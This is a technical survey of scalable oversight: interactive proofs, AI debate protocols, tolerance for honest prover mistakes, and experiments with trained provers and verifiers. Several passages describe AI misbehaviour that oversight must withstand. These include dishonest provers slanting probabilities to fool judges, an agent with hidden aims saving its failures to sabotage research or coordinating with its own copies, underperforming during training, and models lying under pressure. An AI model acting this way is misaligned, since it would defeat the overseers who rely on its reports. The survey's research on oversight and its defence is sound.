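In the table, ℓ is the number of questions asked during the computation, d the number of levels, D the depth of the circuit and n the length of the input. In the first two protocols, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^(−σ). The entries leave out constants, most logarithmic factors, the length of the questions and the overhead of the cryptography.

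| Computation | Prover's computing power | Verifier's questions to the source | Rounds | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-robust, one level | Unlimited | σ/e | D | σ(eℓD + 1/e + n) |
| e-robust, d levels | Unlimited | σd/e | dD | σd(eℓD + 1/e + n) |
| e-robust, any number of levels | Limited | 1/e | Constant | 1/e + n |
| Any, with a low-degree source | Limited | 1 | log n | n |

The third column matters most when people are the source, because a computer can do the rest of the verifier's work. With five levels, e = 5%, and a 1% chance of accepting a false claim, the second protocol needs on the order of 700 questions and the cryptographic one about 90.

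The protocol in the last row does not require robustness, but the source must be a low-degree polynomial. This rules out a human judge, although a database can be converted to this form. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes the questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier compares them at a single random point. Even one wrong value from an honest mistake gives a different polynomial, which disagrees with the right one at nearly every point, so the prover almost always fails the check.

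All four protocols require the verifier to have an exact description of the computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to handle tasks that nobody can describe this way, and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

### An honest prover that predicts the answers

These protocols assume that the honest prover records the source's answers correctly. In the paper's model, it can do this by asking the source every question. But if the purpose is to save human effort, an AI system will have to predict most of the judgements, and some predictions will be wrong.

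Suppose an honest prover gets 1% of 10,000 judgements wrong, and the computation is 5%-robust. The 100 mistakes cannot change the output, so the prover's claim is true. But the prover passes the cryptographic protocol with sixty openings only about 55% of the time, as it would any check that examines sixty entries and rejects at the first error.

The verifier can fix this by counting wrong answers against a threshold, as in tolerant testing. Chen, Kalai and Xi do not propose this change, which is derived here from their soundness proof. Steps 1 and 2 stay the same, and an honest prover passes them even with some wrong answers, provided it ran the computation on the answers in its table. In step 3, the verifier opens 580 positions and accepts if at most 14 answers are wrong.

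By Chernoff's bound, a prover with 1% wrong answers then fails less than 1% of the time. If the claimed output is false, more than 5% of the committed answers are wrong, so the verifier accepts less than 1% of the time, apart from the negligible chance that the prover breaks the cryptography. The strict check gives the same protection against false claims with about 90 openings, so tolerating errors takes about six times as many.

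A prover can still falsify several hundred entries in such a table without being detected. The false entries cannot change the output, but they could mislead someone who later reads individual entries.

The repair works only if the honest error rate is below e. For a 2%-robust computation and a prover with 1% errors, the repair needs about 5,300 openings, more than half the table. For a 1%-robust computation and the same prover, no threshold works, because a table with 1% wrong answers can be at the limit of what robustness covers.

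Human judges may also be inconsistent. Suppose a person asked the same yes-or-no question twice gives different answers 3% of the time, independently of the prover's mistakes. The honest prover's entries then fail 3.9% of the checks, and a table with 5% wrong answers fails 7.7%. The verifier can still tell the two apart with about 1,400 openings.

The same repair is unsafe in the protocols without cryptography, because the prover learns which positions the verifier will check before it sends the entries. It could then use all its allowed errors on the entries that decide the check. When the questions have only one level, a proof of proximity with robust soundness would prevent this, because the true entries for a false claim would usually be too far from any acceptable pattern for a few changes to help. The theorem that Chen, Kalai and Xi use does not guarantee robust soundness.

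### Tolerant proofs of proximity

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies proofs of proximity with the two thresholds of a tolerant tester. An honest prover must usually succeed when the input's distance from the property is at most the lower threshold, and no prover may usually succeed when it is above the upper one. The proofs are intended for auditors checking a company's statistical claims about its model.

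Suppose a company claims that its model refuses 30% of certain requests. The auditor wants to accept the claim if the true rate is within one percentage point of 30%, and reject it if the true rate is more than five points away. In the simplest protocol that Couteau and colleagues describe, the auditor names a random sample of requests, the company reports whether the model refused each one, and the auditor repeats a few of the evaluations.

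With 26,500 requests, the refusal rate in the sample is within one point of the overall rate at least 99% of the time. The auditor accepts only if the reported rate is within two points of the claim and every repeated evaluation matches. If the overall rate is more than five points from the claim, the company must misreport more than 2% of the sample to pass the first check, and 230 repeated evaluations fail to catch this less than 1% of the time. An auditor working alone would need about 6,600 evaluations by the same kind of bound.

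For a gap g between the thresholds, the verifier needs on the order of 1/g evaluations and the honest prover needs on the order of 1/g². Couteau and colleagues prove that neither party can use fewer as long as the verifier's number of evaluations stays below 1/g². They also prove that no protocol for this problem has perfect completeness if both parties read only a small part of the input.

This kind of tolerance allows for an inaccurate claim but not for mistakes in the individual reports. If the company mislabels 1% of the sample by mistake, it passes all 230 exact comparisons only about 10% of the time.

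Couteau and colleagues address this with a second protocol for a prover and verifier who judge some outputs differently. The company states the total for the sample, then the totals for its two halves. The auditor picks a half at random, the company splits that total in the same way, and they continue until one request is left, which the auditor evaluates. No matter how the company splits a false total, the individual values must be off by at least as much on average. The auditor repeats this many times and tolerates some mismatches.

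For yes-or-no judgements, let κ be the fraction of requests on which the two parties disagree. The protocol works whenever g is more than 2κ. The factor of 2 is there because disagreement can both shift the honest company's total by κ and make a fraction κ of its comparisons fail. The auditor needs on the order of g/(g − 2κ)² evaluations. With a gap g of four percentage points and 1% disagreement, this is four times as many as with perfect agreement.

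*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) allows similar error in a different task. The prover proposes a rule for predicting some function and claims that it is nearly the best in a given class. The verifier estimates the rule's error, uses a distance estimator to estimate the smallest error of any rule in the class, and accepts if the two estimates are close. If the verifier must reject rules whose error exceeds the minimum by more than ε, an honest prover can still usually pass with a rule whose error is ε/3 above the minimum.

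Tolerance is harder to achieve for general computations. Couteau and colleagues report independent work on proofs in which the prover and verifier see separate noisy copies of the input, with random errors that stay the same on every read. If the honest prover's copy is clean and the noise rate is known, such proofs exist for every problem that shallow circuits can solve. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, some of these problems have no such proof in the other cases, including when the honest prover's copy is noisy. The threshold repair is consistent with this result because it applies only to computations whose output the errors cannot change.

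## Debate when the honest debater makes mistakes

A single-prover proof needs an exact description of the computation, but few tasks people give AI systems come with one. AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, instead gives the verifier help from a second AI system. One system gives an answer and defends it, the other looks for flaws, and a person judges the small point they end up disagreeing on. Developers would train both systems to win, hoping that telling the truth is the best way to win.

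### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, start with a simple protocol:

1. The prover writes out every step of its work.
2. The opponent names one step that it considers wrong.
3. A person checks that step. The prover wins if the step is right, and the opponent wins if it is wrong.

The protocol is doubly efficient because an honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself, and the verifier needs far less. The person checks only one step, however long the work is. A false conclusion requires at least one wrong step, so an opponent that can find that step always wins.

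The same opponent can also defeat an honest prover over a harmless mistake. Suppose one of an argument's 10,000 steps is wrong but doesn't affect the conclusion. Sixty random checks would miss it 99.4% of the time, but an opponent that finds it always wins. To have an even chance of writing 10,000 flawless steps, the prover needs an error rate of about one in 14,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the provers can predict human judgements very accurately. They leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough, and whether debate can work when the human judge is wrong about some questions.

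### Noisy human judgements

People often disagree about a step, so a second protocol has the prover state probabilities. In one example, the prover reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude studies with clear flaws. It might say that 75% of people would find a particular study clearly flawed. The two debaters then jointly draw a random number, which neither controls, to settle whether the study counts as flawed. If the opponent disputes the 75%, the judge polls people and compares the result with that figure.

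Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing every judgement's probability by at most δ changes the final answer's probability by less than Kδ. Under this condition, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises this figure. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. In the worst case, K is proportional to the number of steps.

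This protocol tolerates very little error. The judge accepts a stated probability if it is within 1/(600K) of the poll's result. For K = 1 that is about 0.17 percentage points, so an honest prover that says 75% when the true figure is 76% will probably lose if challenged. A poll this precise takes about 20 million judgements under the published formula. The constants are loose, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones.

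A debater can misuse even a small tolerance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a debater can slant its stated probabilities slightly to serve a hidden aim and still win.

### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out every step in a form that people can check may take too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may have learned shortcuts that take far more steps to justify to a person than to use. If its reasoning has 1,000 steps and each takes 1,000 smaller steps to justify, the full justification has a million steps. In a recursive debate, the prover writes the 1,000 large steps, the opponent picks one, and the prover expands only that step, for a total of 2,000.

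This works only if the opponent knows which step to pick. Suppose the prover claims that a number is prime, but it is actually the product of two very large primes. The prover divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that one of the 100 claims is false. To find out which, they would have to factor the number, and nobody has published an efficient way to do this on ordinary computers. An opponent that guesses picks the right range 1% of the time, and it guesses correctly in both of the first two rounds only once in 10,000 debates.

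Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020 after seeing it in experiments with human debaters. An argument is obfuscated if both sides know it contains a flaw but neither can find it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier job. It no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. A summary of the original version by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describes how a debate proceeds:

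1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. The judge compares these with the estimator's earlier probability for the whole claim. The prover gains if they are inconsistent in the direction it named, loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction, and gets nothing if it said "about right".
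5. The prover picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges the current claim directly, and the prover gains or loses by the same rule.

The estimator's reward is always the opposite of the prover's. The stakes rise steeply from round to round, so a prover that exposes an error late in the debate gains more than it could have lost in earlier rounds. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if the estimator's first probability favours its answer.

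In the prime number example, the estimator can give each range a 99% chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a range without one, where the estimate is off by one percentage point. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the estimate is off by about a hundredth of a point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from its false claim.

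The proof extends this to every prover. It starts with uniform estimates, checks whether the prover could tell them from the truth, corrects them if so, and repeats until the prover no longer can. The corrections require the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure. It shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would have to find it. In the original version, the estimator's size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, which the theorem treats as a constant.

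The two debaters must have similar abilities. When a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't, Irving replied that the theory models two systems with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. A much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

### Why an honest argument must be stable

Now suppose the prover is honest, and its conclusion depends on 100 true subclaims. A dishonest estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0%, saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a probability of 99%, which is consistent with 0% for the conclusion. The honest prover can point only to an error of one percentage point in each subclaim's probability, and to smaller errors in the next round.

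The judge sees the same probabilities here as in the debate about the prime number, where the prover was lying. The protocol therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and it rejects both arguments.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims change the probability of its conclusion only slightly. Suppose the conclusion holds whenever a majority of the 100 subclaims are true. To give it 0%, the estimator must treat at least 50 subclaims as false in every case. The average probability of all 100 is then at most 50%, so the prover can pick one whose estimate is off by at least 50 points.

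Honest arguments need stability to win, but false claims lose on average even without it. If the prover has only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects that answer, which makes the protocol less useful but no less safe. One stable argument is enough for a true answer to win, even if the prover also has many unstable ones.

The definition of stability has changed since 2025. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported and corrected an error in the original main theorem. The old definition limited changes in each subclaim's conditional probability given the answers to earlier subclaims, while the new one limits changes in its marginal, or overall, probability.

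The difference matters because an estimator's errors can be correlated. Suppose a conclusion depends on a majority vote over 100 true subclaims, and the estimator assigns a 20% probability to a random 50 of them being false together. Each subclaim's marginal probability drops by only 10 points, to 90%, but the majority fails 20% of the time. If every conditional probability were off by at most 10 points, the majority would fail less than once in 10²² cases. A vote therefore limits how fast errors grow from subclaims to conclusion, but under the new definition it does not eliminate them.

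### How accurate the prover must be

The original theorems show how little room they left for honest mistakes. The figures here come from that version. The main theorem concerns yes-or-no questions written in n bits and a parameter e, the size of the errors that the argument must withstand. It has two parts:

- **Completeness.** Suppose the prover can answer every subclaim correctly on all but a fraction γ of inputs, and the argument is stable on all but a fraction γ. Then, on all but a fraction 2γ of inputs, an honest prover's expected reward is at least (1 − e)/n against any estimator.
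- **Soundness.** For every prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward to at most c/n + η, where c is the fraction of inputs that the prover answers correctly. The estimator can make η as small as it likes by using more computation.

With n = 1,000 and e = 0.05, an honest prover earns at least 0.00095 on a typical input. A prover that answers only 70% of inputs correctly earns at most 0.0007 + η on average.

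A second theorem describes what successful training would produce. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the prover commits to the best strategy it can find, knowing that the estimator will respond as well as possible. In any approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 4e of inputs correctly if each of the two conditions in the completeness part fails on at most a fraction e/(4n) of inputs.

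For the same values, e/(4n) is one input in 80,000, while 1 − 4e is 80%. The theorem requires a prover that can answer almost every input perfectly, but guarantees only that it will answer four fifths of them correctly. The condition is strict because an honest prover earns about a thousandth of a point on an ordinary input but could lose about a whole point on one where it makes a mistake. If it failed on one input in a thousand, its losses could cancel its gains.

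At e = 0.05, inputs of 1,000 bits are too short for the theorem's formula to allow even one full level of subclaims. One full level requires 25,600 bits, and at that length the permitted failure rate falls to about one input in two million.

The prover must get every subclaim right, as well as the final answer. If an argument has 10,000 possible subclaims and mistakes are scattered among them, then to fail on at most one input in 80,000, the prover needs an error rate of about one in 800 million per subclaim. A single debate never reaches most of these subclaims, so the practical requirement may be less strict.

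### Challenging a random subclaim

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims and answers yes or no to each. If the opponent can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random for the next round, and a person judges the last subclaim.

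The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. The opponent picks subclaims in proportion to the weights that give this smallest sum, so if the conclusion is false, it picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

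Suppose a conclusion needs a majority of 600 subclaims to be true, and the prover says that 400 are. At least 100 of these 400 must be false to overturn the majority, so each gets a weight of 1/100 and ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead needs all of 100 subclaims to be true, ρ is 100. This relates to the robust computations in *How to Avoid Debate*, because a step whose result withstands errors in 5% of its answers has a ρ of at most about 20.

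Over d rounds, the opponent exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For two rounds with ρ = 4, that is at least one in 16, so 72 debates expose a false claim at least 99% of the time. This guarantee holds for every input, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average. Li and colleagues also prove that a verifier that can learn about human judgement only by asking questions must ask on the order of ρ^d of them.

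Li and colleagues' honest prover must still answer every subclaim correctly. A threshold can relax this requirement, as it did for single-prover proofs, though they do not propose one. The judge should draw the subclaims itself so that a hostile opponent cannot steer the debate towards a mistake. It can do this because the sampling weights depend only on the prover's stated answers and the rule for combining them.

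Suppose 1% of the draws in each of two rounds land on an honest mistake. The honest prover loses at most 2% of debates, while a prover with a false claim loses at least 6.25%. If the judge holds 750 debates and accepts up to 28 losses, it errs less than 1% of the time with either prover. Under the strict rule, which requires the prover to win all 72 debates, the honest prover might pass only 23% of the time.

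With three rounds, this no longer works, because the honest prover could lose up to 3% of debates while a false claim is guaranteed to lose only 1.6% of them. Longer debates need more accurate provers, because each round adds to the honest prover's losses and divides the chance of exposing a lie by ρ.

### Voting over independent evidence

One way to make an argument stable is to support each judgement with several pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. The original prover-estimator paper proved that this works, under its old definition of stability, if there is enough independent evidence for every question a person must answer. The method goes back to John von Neumann, who used it in the 1950s to design reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

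If five independent pieces of evidence are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. If all five rely on the same flawed study, the majority is right only 90% of the time. In either case, the judge may see five pieces that agree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that asking the judge more questions cannot establish independence, which requires some knowledge of where the evidence came from.

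Safety can depend on whether errors in the evidence are independent, even though it does not depend on stability. When a developer replaces one judgement with a vote to make an argument stable, the result of the vote must match the answer to the original question. If the pieces of evidence share an error, the debate may correctly report the result of a misleading vote.

### Unstable steps and accidental mistakes

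The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists several related open problems. According to AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, most real computations have at least one unstable point. For example, a prover may have to interpret a vague question before it gathers any evidence. If it gets the meaning wrong, its argument will fail however much evidence it gathers. The theorems assume that everyone, including the estimator, already knows the right answer at such points, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

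AISI expects accidental mistakes to do less harm than intentional ones. It asks for a proof that an argument needs less stability if it only has to withstand accidents. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and an error in any of ten key steps would overturn the conclusion. A liar needs to falsify only one of the ten. An honest prover that makes mistakes in a random 1% of steps gets all ten right about 90% of the time. This assumes that mistakes are no more common in key steps than in others, which may not be true for a step like interpreting the question.

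Another open problem is to find a threshold theorem for arguments in ordinary language. In computing, such theorems show that if parts fail rarely enough, redundancy can make the whole system as reliable as desired. With three copies of a part that fails 1% of the time, and a perfect majority vote, the failure rate drops to 0.03%. Tripling that whole system in the same way brings the failure rate below one in three million. This requires the copies to fail independently, but three copies of an AI model may share a misconception.

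AISI also suggests aiming for honesty instead of correctness. Under its tentative definition, a prover would count as honest if no simple computation built from its own abilities could distinguish its correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. Such a prover could be wrong and still count as honest, because it had no easy way to notice its mistakes. AISI hopes such a definition would allow weaker requirements for stability and computing power.

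### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

In a comment on the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it should not change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments much. A protocol can always avoid accepting false claims by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes thought the problem had always been to tell certain honest arguments apart from dishonest ones that look the same. Requiring stability rules out many of these honest arguments, including any proof in which every step must be correct.

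Barnes sees two reasons for hope. Honest debaters may usually be able to find short, stable arguments, although there are probably exceptions, such as explaining a translation learned without any parallel texts. Alternatively, a better protocol might detect when debaters would know which part of an argument was flawed, and accept large, unstable arguments in those cases.

Irving agreed, and said that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. AISI hoped to run more debates with human participants and to build datasets that test for obfuscation. Jacob Pfau, another AISI researcher, thought the result should still matter to most people who knew of the problem, since they might not have realised that it threatens only completeness.

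Barnes's objection is hard to dispute because the protocol rejects unstable arguments by design. How much the objection matters in practice depends on how often true answers have stable arguments, which Brown-Cohen and Irving say their paper does not resolve.

### A safety case that allows some errors

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It rests on four claims:

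1. Training has brought the debaters close to the game's equilibrium.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first three claims limit how often the system fails, but not in which cases. A capable system with hidden aims might fail only when human judges cannot catch it, and use all of its few failures for one purpose. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible.

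They respond by limiting the system to settings where a few bad actions cannot do much damage. In their example, the agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. Suppose it would take 200 bad actions to sabotage the research without being caught. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad, it has almost no chance of reaching 200.

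The limit must hold within each session, because an agent with a low average error rate could save all its failures for one session. Buhl and colleagues propose debating every action and retraining the agent at short intervals, so that it has little time to accumulate failures.

They would also hold several debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passes all of them. This rule would reject some sound papers. A developer might accept that, because wrongly rejecting a paper wastes research effort but does no harm.

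Buhl and colleagues do not think the overall argument is strong with current techniques. The agent might refuse to explore its best strategies during training, which would lead developers to mistake a poor equilibrium for a good one. It might also become capable enough to sabotage research with fewer actions, mislead people with statements that are technically true, or coordinate with its copies in other sessions.

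The fourth claim fails where a single action can do unacceptable harm. For such uses, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating many candidate actions before the system takes one. This would reduce the number of bad actions but could not rule them out.

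## Experiments with trained provers and verifiers

Buhl and colleagues outline a safety case that depends on training debaters until they play close to the game's equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried this with small language models in prover-estimator debate, but neither debater learned its role.

### Training prover-estimator debate

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular option was correct and worked down through subclaims to a fixed depth. A stronger model then judged the last claim several times, and its majority verdict counted as the truth.

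Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. After each round of debates, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the true values (0 or 1). An estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25. After every fifth round, they trained the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

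Over up to 100 rounds, the Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely differed from the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50%, although it had access to the passage.

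Guan and Hou identify four assumptions of the theory that failed. The estimator never became calibrated. Subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, so the arguments were not stable. The prover did not adapt to the estimator's errors, and the judging model's verdicts were so noisy that rewards were only weakly related to correctness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had noted that developers can tell from the prover's average reward whether training has worked, and by that test training failed here.

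Guan and Hou's experiment is too small to establish their claim that the failures are structural rather than a result of scale. The one-billion-parameter prover was updated once every five rounds and received at most 20 updates. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou themselves list model size and computing power among the likely causes. They also trained the estimator to predict the judge's verdicts, whereas in the theory its reward is the opposite of the prover's. Since they built no arguments with hidden flaws, the experiment doesn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation, and it can't show how a working debate would treat honest mistakes.

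### Models that prove their own answers

Training has gone much better when the verifier is a fixed algorithm. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer a question and then prove the answer to a verifier written by hand. Soundness holds for every question and every prover, even one with unlimited computing power. A trained model is unlikely to succeed on every question, so Amit and colleagues replace completeness with a success rate, the probability over random questions that the verifier accepts the model's answer.

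The test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42, the model supplies two multipliers, such as 3 and −2, for which 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks that the equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. If the equation holds, any common divisor of 30 and 42 must also divide 6, so none can be larger. Wrong answers have no such proof, so the verifier never accepts them.

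The model had 6.3 million parameters, and the success rates come from 1,000 new pairs of numbers. The last column is calculated here from the other two.

| Training data | Correct | Proved | Correct answers proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 61% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% | 79% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 97% |

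The intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which produces the multipliers, helped most. Reinforcement learning, which updated the model only when the verifier accepted, took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for the other methods. Models trained on only the first few steps of the algorithm could also prove some answers that need more steps, so they had learned to do more than copy the procedure.

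The model in the second row failed to prove 39% of its correct answers. A tolerant verifier would not help, because a multiplier that is off by one proves nothing. But the verifier can safely allow unlimited retries, since no wrong answer can pass. Most of the protocols in earlier sections can't allow this, because every retry gives a dishonest prover another chance to be accepted.

Training the model to prove its answers lowered its correctness by about one percentage point. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a way to avoid such losses. Developers leave the original problem-solving model unchanged and train a second model to rewrite its solution in a form the verifier can check, while keeping the same final answer.

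### Training the verifier as well

For most tasks, nobody can write the verifier by hand. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained the verifier together with the prover on examples with known answers. Their definition of a valid proof system allows for an imperfect prover because it requires only that the verifier's error rates on true and false claims add up to less than 1.

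In the first task, the verifier had to decide whether two small graphs were the same except for their vertex labels. The verifier was a neural network too small to solve the task alone, but with a larger network as prover it learned to classify pairs almost perfectly. A simple strategy for this task is for the verifier to pick a random vertex in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other.

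The second task used 4,877 programming problems, each with one correct solution and one with a subtle bug inserted by a model. The prover, GPT-4o, argued that the code was correct whether or not it was. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, asked questions and then judged whether the code was correct. Protocols with several rounds of questions to one or two provers raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained without a prover.

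Verifiers trained without a prover and verifiers that judged debates rejected too much correct code. They accepted few programs at the start, and training made this worse because each round kept only the runs that ended in a correct verdict, which left few correct acceptances to learn from. To correct this, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's verdict with the true answer in 80% of the runs at first, then in gradually fewer. The acceptance rate rose sharply, and the number of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts fell for every protocol.

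A learned verifier has no soundness guarantee like the one for common divisors. Hammond and Adam-Day measured soundness only against the provers that their own training produced, and a stronger dishonest prover might fool the verifier more often.

### Honest mistakes and lies on the same questions

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) compares how one verifier treats correct answers, honest mistakes and lies. It uses a training-free protocol from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges its weakest subclaim, for up to 12 turns. An answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it.

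The prover was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the verifier was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, the prover's first answer was wrong 47 times, an honest error rate of 24%. In separate runs, Zhang and colleagues gave the prover the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one.

| What the prover defended | Accepted |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 101 of 151 (66.9%) |
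| An honest mistake | 7 of 47 (14.9%) |
| A lie | 12 of 198 (6.1%) |
| A lie, with advice that the verifier was a smaller model | 18 of 198 (9.1%) |

Honest mistakes passed more often than lies, but seven cases are too few to be sure of this. The two groups also differ in difficulty, since the lies cover all 198 questions, while the honest mistakes cover only those the prover got wrong, which are probably hard for the verifier too.

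This verifier would quickly detect a prover that always lies, but it would take much longer to detect one that lies occasionally. It accepts 108 of the honest prover's 198 answers, or 54.5%. If the prover lied on a random 5% of questions and the verifier accepted 9.1% of those lies, the acceptance rate would fall only to 52.3%. By the sampling formula used earlier for tolerant tests, the verifier would need about 18,000 questions to tell these two rates apart with a 1% chance of error in each direction.

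Acceptance may be no evidence that an answer is right on harder questions. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the same pair of models accepted 32% of wrong first answers and 25% of right ones. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, accepted 37% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones.

A weak verifier may do worse by asking questions. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measures how much better an AI system scores with a judge when it argues for the true answer than for a false one. In a small test on 100 school maths problems, this advantage was largest under debate. It was smaller when the judge, GPT-4o-mini, questioned a single system than when the judge decided alone.

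### Lies under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* separates lies from mistakes by questioning a model in two settings. In one, the prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement. In the other, the model answers neutral prompts about the same fact three times, plus two further indirect questions if the fact is yes-or-no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A statement made under pressure is a lie if it contradicts this belief, and the belief is a mistake if it contradicts the facts.

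Across 1,500 examples, the ten models in the benchmark's main table lied between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of the time. Models trained with more computing power made fewer mistakes but did not lie less. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

Those models date from early 2025 or earlier. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the newer model gpt-oss-120b was honest in 88.3% of the cases where its belief was clear, while several others reached about 45%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised a Llama model's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% by adjusting its internal activations.

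Lies of this kind are easy to detect. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a detector that compares a small model's statement under pressure with five neutral answers. On three types of MASK question, it scored a random lie higher than a random honest statement 95% to 99% of the time. However, MASK defines a lie as a statement that conflicts with the neutral answers, so the detector is given the same evidence that is used to label the statement a lie. If a prover told the same lie in both settings, there would be no conflict, and MASK would classify the lie as a mistake.

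### Contradictions between related answers

A verifier that looks for contradictions will also find them in honest answers. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 350 families of questions, each with a base question and logical rewordings of it, such as a double negation. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent across the whole family only 86.6% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini was equally accurate on the base questions but consistent only 60.3% of the time.

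Independent errors at a rate of 1.1% could explain the smaller model's figure only if each family had about 46 versions of its question, so the rewording itself must cause many of the errors. Reasoning before answering raised that model's consistency to 85.4% but brought no overall gain for GPT-5.4.

If a verifier puts 20 such families to an honest prover with GPT-5.4's consistency and rejects at the first contradiction, it will reject the prover about 94% of the time. The verifier could allow a few contradictions instead, but choosing a threshold requires knowing how many a liar produces compared with an honest prover. A liar that answers every version of a question consistently might produce fewer than the honest prover does.

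The prover can also remove contradictions before the verifier sees them. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, 2026) used a logic solver to find conflicts among a model's answers to related questions, then had the model repair them. Across 390 sets of questions, a consistency measure rose from 0.56 to 0.94, while accuracy on individual questions stayed about the same. Consistency after such a repair is therefore weak evidence that the answers are true, and a dishonest prover could use the same solver.

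### Clustered mistakes

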